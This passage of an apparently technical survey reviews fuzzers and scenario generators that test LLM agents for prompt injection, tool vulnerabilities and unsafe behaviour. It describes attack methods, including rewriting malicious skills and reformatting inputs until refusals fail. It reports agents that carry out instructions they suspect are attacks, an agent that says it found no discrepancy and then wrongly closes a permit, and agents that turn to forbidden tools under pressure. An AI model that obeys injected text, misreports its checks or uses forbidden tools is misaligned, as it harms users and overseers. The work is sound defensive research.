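| Model | Original skills that worked as attacks | Rewritten skills that did |
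|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In one of these runs, OpenClaw wrote that the instructions were probably an attack but continued to carry them out. An oracle that checks the agent's messages for signs of suspicion would have misjudged that run.

The results show that an agent's resistance to a known malicious skill is weak evidence that it will resist a revised one. They don't show that greybox feedback helped, because there was no black-box fuzzer for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also don't say how often they ran the original skills, some of which might have succeeded unchanged if given 20 tries each. Eight of the ten skills had the same aim, to make the agent install a malicious program.

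### AutoPI and technique coverage

A fuzzer that keeps every text that works can collect hundreds that all rely on the same trick. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *AUTOPI* that an attack success rate doesn't reveal this, because it measures how often an agent fails, not how many different ways it fails.

AutoPI measures variety with PIAtlas, a classification of injected texts that the same authors published separately in *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026). PIAtlas sorts texts by how the attacker constructs them, such as by disguising their source or making them hard for a filter to read. It leaves out the attacker's goal, and it treats fuzzing as a way of searching for texts instead of a type of text. The version in AutoPI has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

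Technique coverage is the share of these categories in which an attack succeeded at least once. Unlike code coverage, it goes up only when a test finds a failure. A tester could try all 132 sub-techniques on a robust agent and score zero. High technique coverage therefore means that the search tool is effective and that the agent is vulnerable to many kinds of attack.

AutoPI attacks each test case in up to three stages. It can first try a fixed text. A language model then writes one short text for each of 132 sub-techniques, and AutoPI tries each one on the agent. When a text fails, a judge reads the trace and explains what went wrong, and the model rewrites the text up to three times using the same sub-technique. This allows 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts, but AutoPI stops at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis call AutoPI black-box because it has no access to the internals of the agent's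 model, but it is greybox by the usual fuzzing definition because the judge reads the agent's tool calls.

AutoPI was compared on AgentDojo with AutoDojo and two attackers that need preparation. PIMiner builds a library of strategies beforehand, and Climbing the Hill trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The comparison also included a version of AutoPI that skips the list of techniques and only rewrites AgentDojo's standard text.

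| Attacker | Techniques with a success, of 34 | ASR in banking, Slack and travel |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full list of techniques | 31 | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, rewriting one text | 20 | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 81.7% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 96.9% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 62.2% |

The success rates come from runs that used roughly equal compute, except AutoDojo's, which used about three times as much. The technique counts come from longer runs, which also included the Workspace environment for every attacker except AutoDojo.

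The attacker that succeeded most often did not find the most techniques. More than 99% of the successful texts in Climbing the Hill used the same technique. AutoPI shows the same trade-off within its own results. Following the full list found 11 more techniques than rewriting one good text, but succeeded on fewer test cases.

### What a general search leaves unexplored

An untested technique matters to a developer because an attacker needs only one that works. Let *R*꜀ be the share of scenarios in which an agent withstands the best attacker who uses only technique class *c*. The agent's share against an attacker who can use any class is at most its lowest *R*꜀. A test that omits the class with the lowest *R*꜀ will make the agent look safer than it is.

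Damianakis and Psounis cite figures from Google DeepMind suggesting that an adaptive attacker free to write anything might not find the class of attack a model is weakest against, though in principle it should. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model withstood it in only 36% of the same scenarios. So in at least 24% of the scenarios, the restricted attacker succeeded where the general one had failed. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't pursue it far enough.

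Narrow searches can also do harm later, when developers train models on the successful attacks. In another experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The evidence that AutoPI solves this problem is weaker. AutoPI writes its texts from PIAtlas, and Damianakis and Psounis also use PIAtlas to count coverage, so part of any advantage comes from the choice of measure. To limit bias, they had a separate model label every successful text, and withheld which attacker had written it and which technique it was meant to use. They also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner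 20.4, a much smaller lead than 31 to 22.

When variety was measured without PIAtlas, AutoPI's texts were about as varied as PIMiner's over all the test cases by one method of comparing texts, and less varied by another. On the cases that AgentDojo's standard text did not break, AutoPI's texts were more varied by both methods.

AutoPI did not keep its advantage on IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios. In samples of eight successes each, PIMiner covered an average of 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner's texts combined about five techniques each, while AutoPI's combined fewer than two. Combining techniques raises coverage in small samples, but the success of a text that combines five techniques doesn't show that any of them would work alone.

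According to the abstract, AutoPI's success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer and more robust model, is 20% to 50% higher than the other attackers'. These percentages come from very few successful attacks. AutoPI succeeded on six of 97 test cases, and PIMiner and Climbing the Hill succeeded on five each. On the 57 cases that AutoDojo also attempted, AutoPI succeeded on six and AutoDojo on four. AgentDojo's standard text had already succeeded on four of the 97 on the first attempt.

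Technique coverage doesn't show whether an agent resisted the techniques that have no successes. In the full AutoPI search against Qwen3.6-35B, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques appeared in none of the successful texts. But AutoPI stops work on a test case as soon as one text succeeds, and it tries most methods of disguising text near the end of its list. Some of those 54 may have failed every time, while others may not have been tried because an earlier text had already worked. To learn which techniques an agent resists, a developer would have to let AutoPI continue after its first success and record every technique it tried.

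## Fuzzing the code behind the tools

AgentVigil, VeriGrey and AutoPI look for text that makes a model misuse tools that work as intended. Several other fuzzers look for defects in the tools themselves. For example, a tool might use a file name without checking it, or its description might leave out a limit that the code enforces. These fuzzers use the model mainly to pass inputs to the faulty tool.

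### From source to sink

Suppose the invoice assistant's `look_up_supplier` takes a name and pastes it into the text of a database query. Databases give some characters a special meaning, so a name that contains them could change the query, perhaps to return every supplier's record. The usual fix is to send the name separately from the query, so the database treats it only as data.

An attacker can reach this defect by emailing an invoice. `read_attachment` returns the text of the PDF, the model copies the supplier's name into a call to `look_up_supplier`, and the tool puts the name into the query. The PDF is the source, the point where untrusted data enters, and the database call is the sink, the dangerous operation that the data may reach. Security researchers call such a defect a taint-style vulnerability because the untrusted data taints every value computed from it.

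Source-to-sink analysis looks for this path in the code. A program works backwards from the database call and finds that the query contains the name, which is an argument of the tool, so whoever controls the argument can influence the query. There would be no such path if the query's text were fixed, and a strict check on the name would block the path.

The step before this is harder to analyze because no line of code connects `read_attachment` to `look_up_supplier`. The model connects them while the agent runs, and it may copy the name exactly, tidy it up or refuse to use it. Code analysis can show that one tool's output would fit another's input, but testers have to run the agent to see whether the model passes the data on.

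Code analysis alone can produce mostly false alarms. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the existing analyser LLMSmith on 20 open-source agents. Only 10 of the 342 vulnerabilities it reported were real. Some false alarms involved sinks that users could not influence, and others involved code that already checked its inputs. LLMSmith also missed 25 real vulnerabilities, nine of them because agents often choose which code to call only at run time.

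### Driving an agent along a chain of tools

In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) look for vulnerabilities that take several tool calls to trigger. In their main example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step makes sense for the request, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that the agent runs.

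ChainFuzzer works backwards from the dangerous operation:

1. It finds the sinks. A catalogue lists functions that run commands, run code, send network requests, fill in templates or query databases. A tool counts as a sink tool only if its inputs can influence what one of these functions receives.
2. It adds the tools that could come before. One tool can feed another directly, as when a search returns an address that a download tool accepts, or indirectly, as when one tool saves a file that another reads later. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would need.
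3. It writes a prompt for each chain and runs the agent on it. If the trace shows that the agent skipped a step or used the wrong value, a language model edits that part of the prompt. ChainFuzzer accepts a prompt once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row.
4. It tests the sink. ChainFuzzer places a test input in the user's message or in outside content that the agent reads, and a check at the sink looks for its effect. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the form of the test input and tries again.

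Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agents, all using GPT-5.1. It found 199 sink tools among the agents' 998 tools, built 2,388 chains and wrote reliable prompts for 2,213 of them. In a sample of 200 chains, editing the prompts raised the share of runs in which the agents completed the intended chain from 27% to 95%.

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents. Triggering 302 of these vulnerabilities (82.74%) required more than one tool. The search used 120.8 million tokens and found 3.02 vulnerabilities per million.

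| What the sink does | Test input from the user | Test input from outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a command | 82 | 39 |
| Runs code | 53 | 26 |
| Sends a network request | 44 | 53 |
| Fills in a template | 17 | 6 |
| Queries a database | 29 | 16 |
| Total | 225 | 140 |

If only employees use a company's invoice assistant, the company would worry most about the last column, because outsiders can send invoices but can't type requests. For an agent on a public website, both columns matter.

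ChainFuzzer's prompts lead the agent through the chain step by step, so a finding shows that untrusted data can get from source to sink, but not how often an ordinary request would take it there. The oracle also differs between sinks. For commands, the test input only has to reach the function that runs them, so a command counted as a finding could still fail, for example because a sandbox blocks it. For code, templates and databases, ChainFuzzer also requires a visible effect.

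Fixing the 365 vulnerabilities may take well under 365 repairs. Every chain ends in one of the 199 sink tools, so some tools must account for several vulnerabilities, and one new check in such a tool might remove all the vulnerabilities that end there. The 82.74% therefore describes the routes to faults better than the faults themselves.

Wu and colleagues conclude that testing one tool at a time would miss most of these vulnerabilities. They didn't run another fuzzer on the same agents, so the conclusion is based on ChainFuzzer's own findings. When they switched off the step that builds chains, ChainFuzzer found 63 vulnerabilities, which is also the number that need only one tool. It found 96 with the prompt editing switched off and 132 without the changes to refused inputs.

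### Aiming at one dangerous call

AgentFuzz, built by Liu and colleagues, aims each search at one call to a sink rather than exploring as much of the program as possible. Researchers call this directed fuzzing.

AgentFuzz first traces which functions lead to the sink and has a language model write a request from their names. A function called `look_up_supplier`, for example, suggests asking for a supplier's details. AgentFuzz runs the agent on each request and gives the request a score:

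score = 0.5 × *S* + 0.5 / *x* − penalty.

*S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match those that lead to the sink. *x* is the number of steps in the code between the nearest function that ran and the sink. The penalty on a request grows each time AgentFuzz picks it, so that AgentFuzz doesn't work on one request forever.

Suppose the sink is the database call in `look_up_supplier`. A request that makes the assistant call that tool might be rated 10 and stop two steps short of the sink, for a score of 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 before any penalty. A request that only makes the assistant search its email might be rated 2 and have no known path to the sink, for a score of 1.

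AgentFuzz then changes the best request in one of two ways. If the agent called the wrong tool, a language model rewrites the request to suit the right one. If the agent called the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the path, AgentFuzz works out a value that would satisfy it and puts that value into the part of the request that became the tool's argument. For example, if `look_up_supplier` queried the database only for names beginning with "SUP-", AgentFuzz would add that prefix to the name.

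Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on the same 20 agents as LLMSmith, with GPT-4o as the model. Each agent offers a web service, and the attacker is a malicious user of that service. AgentFuzz examined 828 sink calls for up to five minutes each and found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. Manual checks confirmed that an attacker could exploit all 34. The vulnerabilities have received at least 23 CVE IDs, which identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws.

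| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full | 34 |
| No language-model rating in the score | 27 |
| Requests picked at random | 26 |
| No changes to the first requests | 25 |
| Standard attack texts instead of generated requests | 19 |

Most of the gain over choosing requests at random seems to come from the language model's rating. Choosing by distance alone found only one more vulnerability than random choice, perhaps because the distance is unknown whenever the analysis can't follow a call. The first requests alone found 25 of the 34 vulnerabilities, so for many sinks, asking for the right tool was enough.

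Liu and colleagues report a recall of 97% for AgentFuzz, but that figure covers only vulnerabilities they already knew about. They also checked by hand 83 of the roughly 790 sink calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged, and found one real vulnerability. At that rate, the 790 calls would contain about ten. One case is too few for a good estimate, and the true number could be anything from one to about fifty.

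In the missed case, the agent stored the harmful text from one message and used it only in a later one. AgentFuzz tests single requests, so it can't find a vulnerability that takes two requests to trigger.

The difference between ChainFuzzer's 365 findings and AgentFuzz's 34 is not a reliable measure of how much better one tool is. Although the two samples shared thirteen agents, the tests were run about a year apart with different models, and ChainFuzzer may count several routes to the same fault as separate findings. The tools differ less in tokens used per finding. AgentFuzz used an average of 0.69 million tokens per agent and found about 2.5 vulnerabilities per million tokens.

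### Testing a tool without the model

Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) call each tool directly in *ToFu*, without running the agent. This is much faster. ToFu made about 43 calls per second, so a 60-second search allows roughly 2,600 calls, compared with VeriGrey's 100 agent runs for a whole campaign. They also say a tool should treat every argument as potentially hostile, since an attacker who influences what the model reads may also influence what it writes.

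ToFu derives its oracle for each tool from the usage description given to the model. Suppose `read_attachment` is described as reading "a file from the attachments folder". This implies that the tool should never open a file anywhere else. If a strange file name makes it return a payroll file from another folder, the call violates the description even though it succeeds and nothing crashes.

ToFu has 74 ready-made checks, such as whether a file lies outside the permitted folder. A language model reads the tool's description, chooses the checks that apply and writes some initial inputs. The fuzzer then runs without the model, changing the inputs and keeping those that reach new code. Ordinary programs determine whether a call broke a rule, where possible by monitoring which files the tool opens and which addresses it contacts. Otherwise, they check whether the tool accepted an input that it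 should have rejected.

Ananto and colleagues used ToFu to test 273 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. Manual review removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates, leaving 253 bugs in 118 servers. Most seem less serious than the bugs ChainFuzzer found. In 115 cases, the tool repeated harmful text in its output without making it safe, and in 58 it let an input forge log entries. Another 64 involved files outside the permitted folder, and only three let an input run a command.

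Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the same servers. One of them, *VIPER-MCP* (2026), finds paths from a tool's arguments to a sink and then has an agent try to confirm them.

| Analyser | What it reports | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Tools that break a documented or standard rule | 118 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own review of each tool | 119 | 71 |
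| CodeQL | Known weaknesses in the code | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | Tool errors and wrong answers | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, code analysis | Possible paths to a sink | 48 | 36 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed | Paths that an agent followed | 11 | 7 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Suspicious descriptions and code that doesn't match them | 46 | 23 |

The analysers look for different things, so the table isn't a ranking of them. Manual review also reduced ToFu's figure from 147 to 118, while the other figures are what each analyser reported.

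A server that ToFu doesn't flag may not be safe. Other analysers flagged some servers that ToFu didn't, and about 63% of these failed to start, hung or rejected every input before their main code ran. One server had 123 tools, and all but one failed because the testers had no login for the service behind them.

Results also vary between runs, even though the search doesn't use a model. Ananto and colleagues repeated the full test three times with the same checks and initial inputs. The runs found 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Giving the fuzzer more time helps a little. The 60-second searches found 231 of the 253 verified bugs, and the other 22 appeared only in much longer searches on a smaller set of servers.

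The language model's choice of checks matters because a check in the wrong place produces false alarms. When ToFu ran all 74 checks on every tool, it made more than twice as many reports as when the model chose the checks. On the tools flagged only when all the checks ran, over 90% of the reports were false. But the extra checks also found 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed with the model's choices, including five in one server where the model had chosen a check that works only for another programming language.

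ToFu doesn't yet test sequences of calls, but it can still find some of the faults at the end of ChainFuzzer's chains, because it gives hostile input directly to the last tool. It would miss a fault that appears only after another call has saved a file or created a record. It also can't show whether an agent would ever pass the hostile input to the tool.

### Tools with wrong or incomplete descriptions

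A tool's code can be correct while its description misleads the model. Suppose `look_up_supplier` needs the supplier's full registered name, but its description lists the input only as "a name". The assistant searches for "Harlow Paper" instead of "Harlow Paper Ltd" and finds nothing. It may then pay without checking the account.

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) searches for two kinds of problems caused by bad tool descriptions. To find tool errors, it first fuzzes the tool alone until an input makes the tool fail. It then prompts a language model to call the tool with that input, and drops the input if the model refuses because the input doesn't fit the tool's description. Otherwise, the model writes a user request that contains the input, and ToolFuzz keeps the request if the tool fails again when the agent handles it. One map-search tool rejected any query of 100 characters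 or more, a limit its description didn't mention.

ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers by wording the same request in several ways. In one test, four requests for a grocery shop near San Jose produced four different searches. One returned ten results and the others returned none. ToolFuzz reports a failure only if the tool calls differ, the tool's outputs differ and a language model judges the final answer to be wrong.

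Milev and colleagues ran ToolFuzz on 32 common tools from LangChain, an agent-building framework, and 35 that they wrote themselves. They report that it found 20 times as many failing requests as two simpler methods that prompt a language model to write tests. Many failing requests can come from the same gap in a tool's description, so ToolFuzz did not necessarily find 20 times as many faults. Wrong answers are also harder to confirm than tool errors. According to Ananto and colleagues, Milev and colleagues found that 46% of the wrong answers ToolFuzz reported were false alarms.

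On the 273 MCP servers, ToolFuzz reported tool errors in 200 tools and wrong answers in 114. Ananto and colleagues did not check the wrong answers by hand.

### Who can fix the fault

A tester can tell a code failure from a model failure by imagining an ordinary program calling the tool with the same argument. If the tool would still contradict its description or break a basic security rule, its code is at fault, whatever the model did. If the tool would behave correctly, the fault lies in the model's choice to make the call, the description that led to that choice, or the decision to give the agent that tool.

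| What happens | Where the fault lies | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A PDF tells the assistant to pay another account, and it does | The model's choice | The model's developer, or the company by restricting payments |
| A supplier's name in an ordinary invoice changes a database query | The tool's code | The tool's developer |
| A PDF tells the assistant to look up a harmful name, and the name changes the query | Both | The tool's developer can stop the harm, and the model's developer can make it rarer |
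| A lookup fails because the description omits a requirement | The description | The tool's developer |
| The assistant downloads a script and runs it, with tools that both work as described | The combination of tools | The company that built the agent |

Liu and colleagues found that agent developers often write safety rules into the prompt, relying on the model to refuse, where ordinary software would check the input in code. Such rules stop some attacks. In tests of 100 vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer had confirmed, the original inputs succeeded in only 18.2% of trials, but the rate rose to 88.6% after ChainFuzzer changed the form of the inputs. The second rate would probably be lower on untested chains, since the sample contained only confirmed vulnerabilities. Even so, a refusal that depends on the form of the input is a poor substitute for a check in the tool's code, which also keeps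 working if the company changes models.

Combinations of tools are the hardest case, and researchers disagree about whether they count as vulnerabilities. VIPER-MCP confirmed four exploits on servers where ToFu found nothing, all in tools meant to run code or commands. Ananto and colleagues argue that such a tool breaks no rule by doing its job. Wu and colleagues would count a chain of tools as a vulnerability if it carries untrusted code into such a tool. Both positions are reasonable because ToFu tests a tool and ChainFuzzer tests an agent. But ChainFuzzer's 302 multi-tool findings may include both faulty tools and dangerous combinations of sound tools, and these need different fixes.

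*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75 open-source projects for similar vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed seven and fixed five.

For combinations, Wu and colleagues suggest recording where each value came from and blocking outside values at the sink, much as CaMeL and ROPE do. The record must follow the value from one tool to the next, so the harness would need to keep it. The developer of a script-running tool can't add this protection alone, because the tool receives only the script and no information about its origin, such as a stranger's web page.

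## Generating whole scenarios with language models

In scenario synthesis, a language model writes the whole test case: the user's request, the contents of the environment, the tools or the results they return, and the criterion for a violation. By contrast, VeriGrey changes only the planted text, and ToFu changes only a tool's arguments.

For the invoice assistant, a fuzzer might reword the passage in Harlow Paper's PDF a hundred times. A scenario generator given only the list of five tools might write one case where a supplier announces a merger and a new bank account, and another where two employees give conflicting instructions about the same invoice. The generator can produce situations the tester never considered, but it can also write a request that the tools can't fulfil or a criterion that fails an agent for behaving well. In the results, these mistakes look like failures by the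 agent.

The approach goes back at least to ToolEmu (2024), which looked for risky behaviour by having a language model imitate an agent's tools.

### From a list of tools to 1,920 test cases

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates test cases from an agent's tools and a broad risk, such as leaking sensitive information. The paper tests each of 16 agents for four risks. Together, the agents have 123 tools for email, banking, travel and similar work.

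For each agent and risk, GPT-5 first lists six specific bad outcomes, such as leaking a password. It then writes five test cases for each outcome, one at a time. Each case contains a request, the content the agent will find (an email, for instance), a note of whether that content is malicious, and the sequence of tool calls that would lead to the bad outcome. The prompt for each new case includes the earlier cases for that outcome and an instruction to use a different sequence of calls or a different source of harm.

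Zhou and colleagues generate 1,920 test cases, five for each combination of 16 agents, four risks and six outcomes. They compare these with 429 fixed cases from Agent-SafetyBench, apparently the part of that benchmark that suits the same agents. They measure variety by counting the distinct sequences of tool calls for each agent and risk.

| Method | Distinct sequences, average |
|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 5.8 |
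| 30 cases, each written independently | 15.6 |
| Six outcomes first, then independent cases | 18.3 |
| Six outcomes first, then cases that must differ from earlier ones | 28.4 |

The last three rows all use 30 cases, so they can be compared fairly. Among them, showing the model its earlier cases prevents the most repeats. The gap between 28.4 and 5.8 comes mostly from the number of cases. When Zhou and colleagues drew 429 of their own cases at random, the average fell to 6.6. A set of 429 has only about 6.7 cases for each combination of agent and risk, so almost every generated case had its own sequence. Most of the fixed cases did too.

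The count is also based on planned sequences, which agents don't always carry out in full. In successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, the agent carried out the full sequence 63.5% of the time.

### Revising the cases that an agent refuses

A case written this way often makes the danger obvious, so an agent that refuses it may still fail on a subtler version. Zhou and colleagues therefore have another language model rewrite the request or the environment if the agent avoids the bad outcome. The agent then tries again, for up to three rounds. The rewriting model picks from a list of strategies, such as adding urgency or background detail, and must keep the same outcome, tool sequence and intent.

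The test of this step covered 384 of the 1,920 cases. The table shows the share of initially refused cases that led to the bad outcome within three rewrites by DeepSeek-R1.

| What the rewriting model receives | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original case | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Earlier rewrites and the fact that they failed | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Earlier rewrites and the agent's traces | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

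Adding the traces raises success by 5 to 8 points. The experiments on VeriGrey could not separate this effect from the choice of which texts to develop further. Here the process develops every refused case, so the gain must come from the information the trace gives the rewriting model. But the gain is a small number of cases, about 15 for the 8 points on GPT-5-mini.

Including the cases that needed no revision, the agents reached the bad outcome in 73% to 85% of cases. Calculated from the two sets of figures, their failure rate before any revision was between half and two-thirds. Some of those failures depend on a debatable criterion. In one example, the user asks the agent to email the user's own social security number to a friend. An agent that complies is counted as having leaked sensitive information, though another tester might say that it did what its user wanted.

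DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and is expensive to run on thousands of cases. For SIRAJ, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on R1's successful rewrites, shortened to a fixed four-part form: what the case tests, why earlier attempts failed, which strategies to use and how to apply them. They then trained it further with rewards for successful attacks. Its success rate on cases that GPT-5-mini had refused rose from 25.9% to 49.7%, close to R1's 50.3% when reasoning in the same form. On agents whose tools had not appeared in training, the small model improved but still did worse than R1. SafeAudit, a method that builds tests combinatorially, later used SIRAJ as a baseline.

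### Expanding from handwritten examples

SIRAJ gives the generator only a few general examples. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) specifies much more in advance. It divides agent failures into 16 types, such as drifting from the original goal or trusting misleading context. For each type, it describes how the failure happens, what the safe and risky paths look like, what kind of tools the agent needs and how to judge the run. Experts then write seven complete scenarios.

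GPT-5.4 writes 100 scenarios of each type from the description and the seven handwritten examples. After scoring by Claude Opus 4.7 and rule-based checks, 60 of each type remain, with a limit on how many share a similar subject or set of tools. Adding the seven examples gives 67 scenarios per type and 1,072 in total.

In one scenario, an assistant for a building-permit office has to update a permit. According to a summary, the building passed every inspection, but the original records show that it still needs a fire-safety reinspection. GPT-5.4 plays a user who pushes for speed and adapts to the agent's actions for up to four turns. One agent checked the records, wrote that it had found no discrepancy, and then closed the permit. No outsider planted an instruction in this scenario, so a prompt-injection fuzzer would not have tested for this failure.

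Jia and colleagues report that judges rated 47.1% of runs across 12 agents unsafe. They call this an attack success rate, but it includes any failure of the type the scenario describes. The rate was below 10% for agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5, and above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model.

As with AgentDojo, the average depends on the mix of cases. Here the designers gave all 16 types equal weight, which real work is unlikely to match, and the rate for misleading context alone was 77.9%. Allowing longer conversations also raised the share of unsafe runs on 180 scenarios, from 43.3% with a limit of four turns to 49.4% with a limit of ten.

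### Keeping the scenarios that a model failed

A generator produces many scenarios that no agent fails, and testers are tempted to discard them. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) did this when building *AgentRedBench*, a benchmark of prompt injection through business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. They work for StackOne, and their paper also presents a filter they developed against such attacks.

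A language model wrote most of the raw scenarios, with some handwritten examples, and each had to pass through three cuts.

| Stage | Scenarios left |
|---|---|
| Raw scenarios | 1,731 |
| An attack worked at least partly on Claude Haiku 4.5 during writing | 648 |
| No more than five per combination of service and attack type | 258 |
| Completed before the time limit | 215 |

On the final 215, the attack success rate ranged from 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney call these rates an upper bound on those from a random sample, and rely on the models' ranking instead.

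How much the rates overstate the risk depends on why the other 1,083 raw scenarios never worked on Haiku. They may be a mixture of broken scenarios and sound ones that Haiku handled correctly. Dingeto and Leeney attribute the exclusion of all 1,516 scenarios outside the final set to faults such as invented tool names, but that can't be right for 433 of them, which had passed the Haiku filter and were dropped because of the cap or the time limit.

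The difference is large. The rate over the whole pool is

share kept × rate on kept scenarios + share dropped × rate on dropped scenarios.

The filter kept 648 of 1,731 scenarios, or 37%. If every dropped scenario was broken, Sonnet's failure rate stays at 32%. If every dropped scenario was sound and Sonnet would have resisted them all, its failure rate over the whole pool is 0.37 × 32%, or about 12%. Both figures assume that the final 215 scenarios resemble the 648. Sonnet might also have failed some scenarios that Haiku resisted, so calling 32% an upper bound assumes that the dropped scenarios are harder to exploit on every model.

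Choosing scenarios because one model failed them can also distort how models rank. Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of 1,000 scenarios, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 100 scenarios that A failed, B will fail about ten of them. B then looks ten times safer than A, although the two are equally safe on the full set.

In AgentRedBench, this bias counts against Haiku. Its rate was 79.5%, 47 points above Sonnet's. Dingeto and Leeney attribute the gap to differences in safety training, but some of it may come from the filter. Sonnet's 32-point lead over GPT-5.4-nano, the next most resistant model, is better evidence because neither model chose the scenarios. The failures also seem to overlap between models, since Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse than Haiku on a set built from Haiku's failures.

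Each of the 215 scenarios entered the set only after an attack had worked at least partly on Haiku. When Dingeto and Leeney ran them again on Haiku, with newly written attacks and up to five attempts each, an attack succeeded in 79.5% of the scenarios and none did in the other fifth, so some scenarios had passed the filter on a lucky run.

A failure rate on a selected set is therefore most useful for comparing agents that played no part in the selection, or two versions of one such agent. A company can't use it to estimate how often its agent will fail in real use. Even the failure rate on the full pool of 1,731 wouldn't show that, because the pool consists of attacks a language model was asked to write rather than a sample of real traffic.

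### Checking that a scenario works

A broken scenario can produce a failure on every run, so repeating the test won't show that the scenario is at fault. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) check each part of a scenario as they generate it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes what a user might want, then the request, the tool results, the correct sequence of tool calls, and the criteria for a good reply. After each stage, scripts check the structure and the model checks the meaning, and any part that fails is rewritten. Some scenarios then get a second version in which a tool returns an error, incomplete data or planted instructions.

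Agents built on three different models run every scenario. At least two annotators then read each scenario along with its traces, and it stays in the benchmark only if they all approve. When they reject a scenario, the researchers improve the generator's instructions instead of fixing that scenario. After three of these cycles, the benchmark had 580 scenarios.

Naik and colleagues describe one rejected test case. A customer asks for the refund status of all returned orders, but the tool that lists orders can't filter for returns. The generator's supposedly correct answer used four order numbers that no tool had supplied, so an agent graded against it would have failed for not guessing them. The answer was clearly wrong, but the request may still have been possible to fulfill, because an agent could have listed every order and checked each for a refund.

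They also removed scenarios with several equally good solutions, because these led to inconsistent scores. Removing them makes the criterion more reliable but leaves out much of what makes real requests difficult. They don't report how many scenarios the annotators rejected, which would have shown how often the automatic checks miss a fault. The same model wrote the scenarios, checked them and judged the final runs, so a misunderstanding could go unnoticed at every step except the human review.

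Each scenario in *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) offers a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one that would achieve the same result. The agent must gather information before it can use the safe tool, and a program proves that it can get everything it needs. Suppose the invoice assistant's safe tool is `pay_invoice`, which needs an amount and an account. The assistant starts with the supplier's name. It can use `search_email` to find a message from that supplier, `read_attachment` to get the amount from the message, and `look_up_supplier` to get the account. The program adds each new fact to what the assistant can know, and accepts the scenario only if those facts eventually include both the amount and the account.

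This guarantees that the agent can call the safe tool with the right arguments, but the tool is designed to always return an error. The agent learns that the error is not its fault, and messages press it harder and harder to finish the task, which it can only do by using the forbidden tool. A high failure rate therefore shows that an agent often turns to the forbidden tool when the safe one fails, and is weak evidence of how it behaves when its tools work. Language models and ordinary tests check every stage of generation, and Sehwag and colleagues also had experts at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, review and refine the scenarios.

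Jia and colleagues had two students with a background in AI each rate a sample of 160 generated scenarios for realism, tool quality and fit with the scenario's failure type. A judgment counted as a pass if all three ratings were at least "acceptable", and 307 of the 320 judgments passed (95.9%).

The two annotators agreed on 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9%), but they never rejected the same one. They made 13 failing judgments in total and disagreed on 13 scenarios, so each failing judgment must have concerned a different scenario. If each annotator had rejected 4% of the scenarios at random, they would also have agreed on about 92%. The check suggests that few scenarios are obviously bad, but it gives no reliable way to identify those that are. Naik and colleagues' rule, which requires both annotators to approve a scenario, would have removed 13 of the 160.

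The sample may also be better than the rest of the scenarios. It consisted of the first ten of each type in the order the filter left them. If the filter sorted them from highest to lowest score, the annotators read only the top-scoring ones.

### Whether the scenarios are realistic

A common objection to synthetic scenarios is that no real company works the way they describe, so a failure in one is weak evidence of how an agent behaves in real use. A related objection is that the agent may recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave differently.

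Human ratings partly address the objection about realism. In Jia and colleagues' sample, annotators nearly always rated the role, task, pressure and consequences as at least acceptable. They complained more often about unclear tasks and wrong labels than about implausible situations. But they rated each scenario separately, so their ratings don't show whether the scenarios together are a realistic mix.

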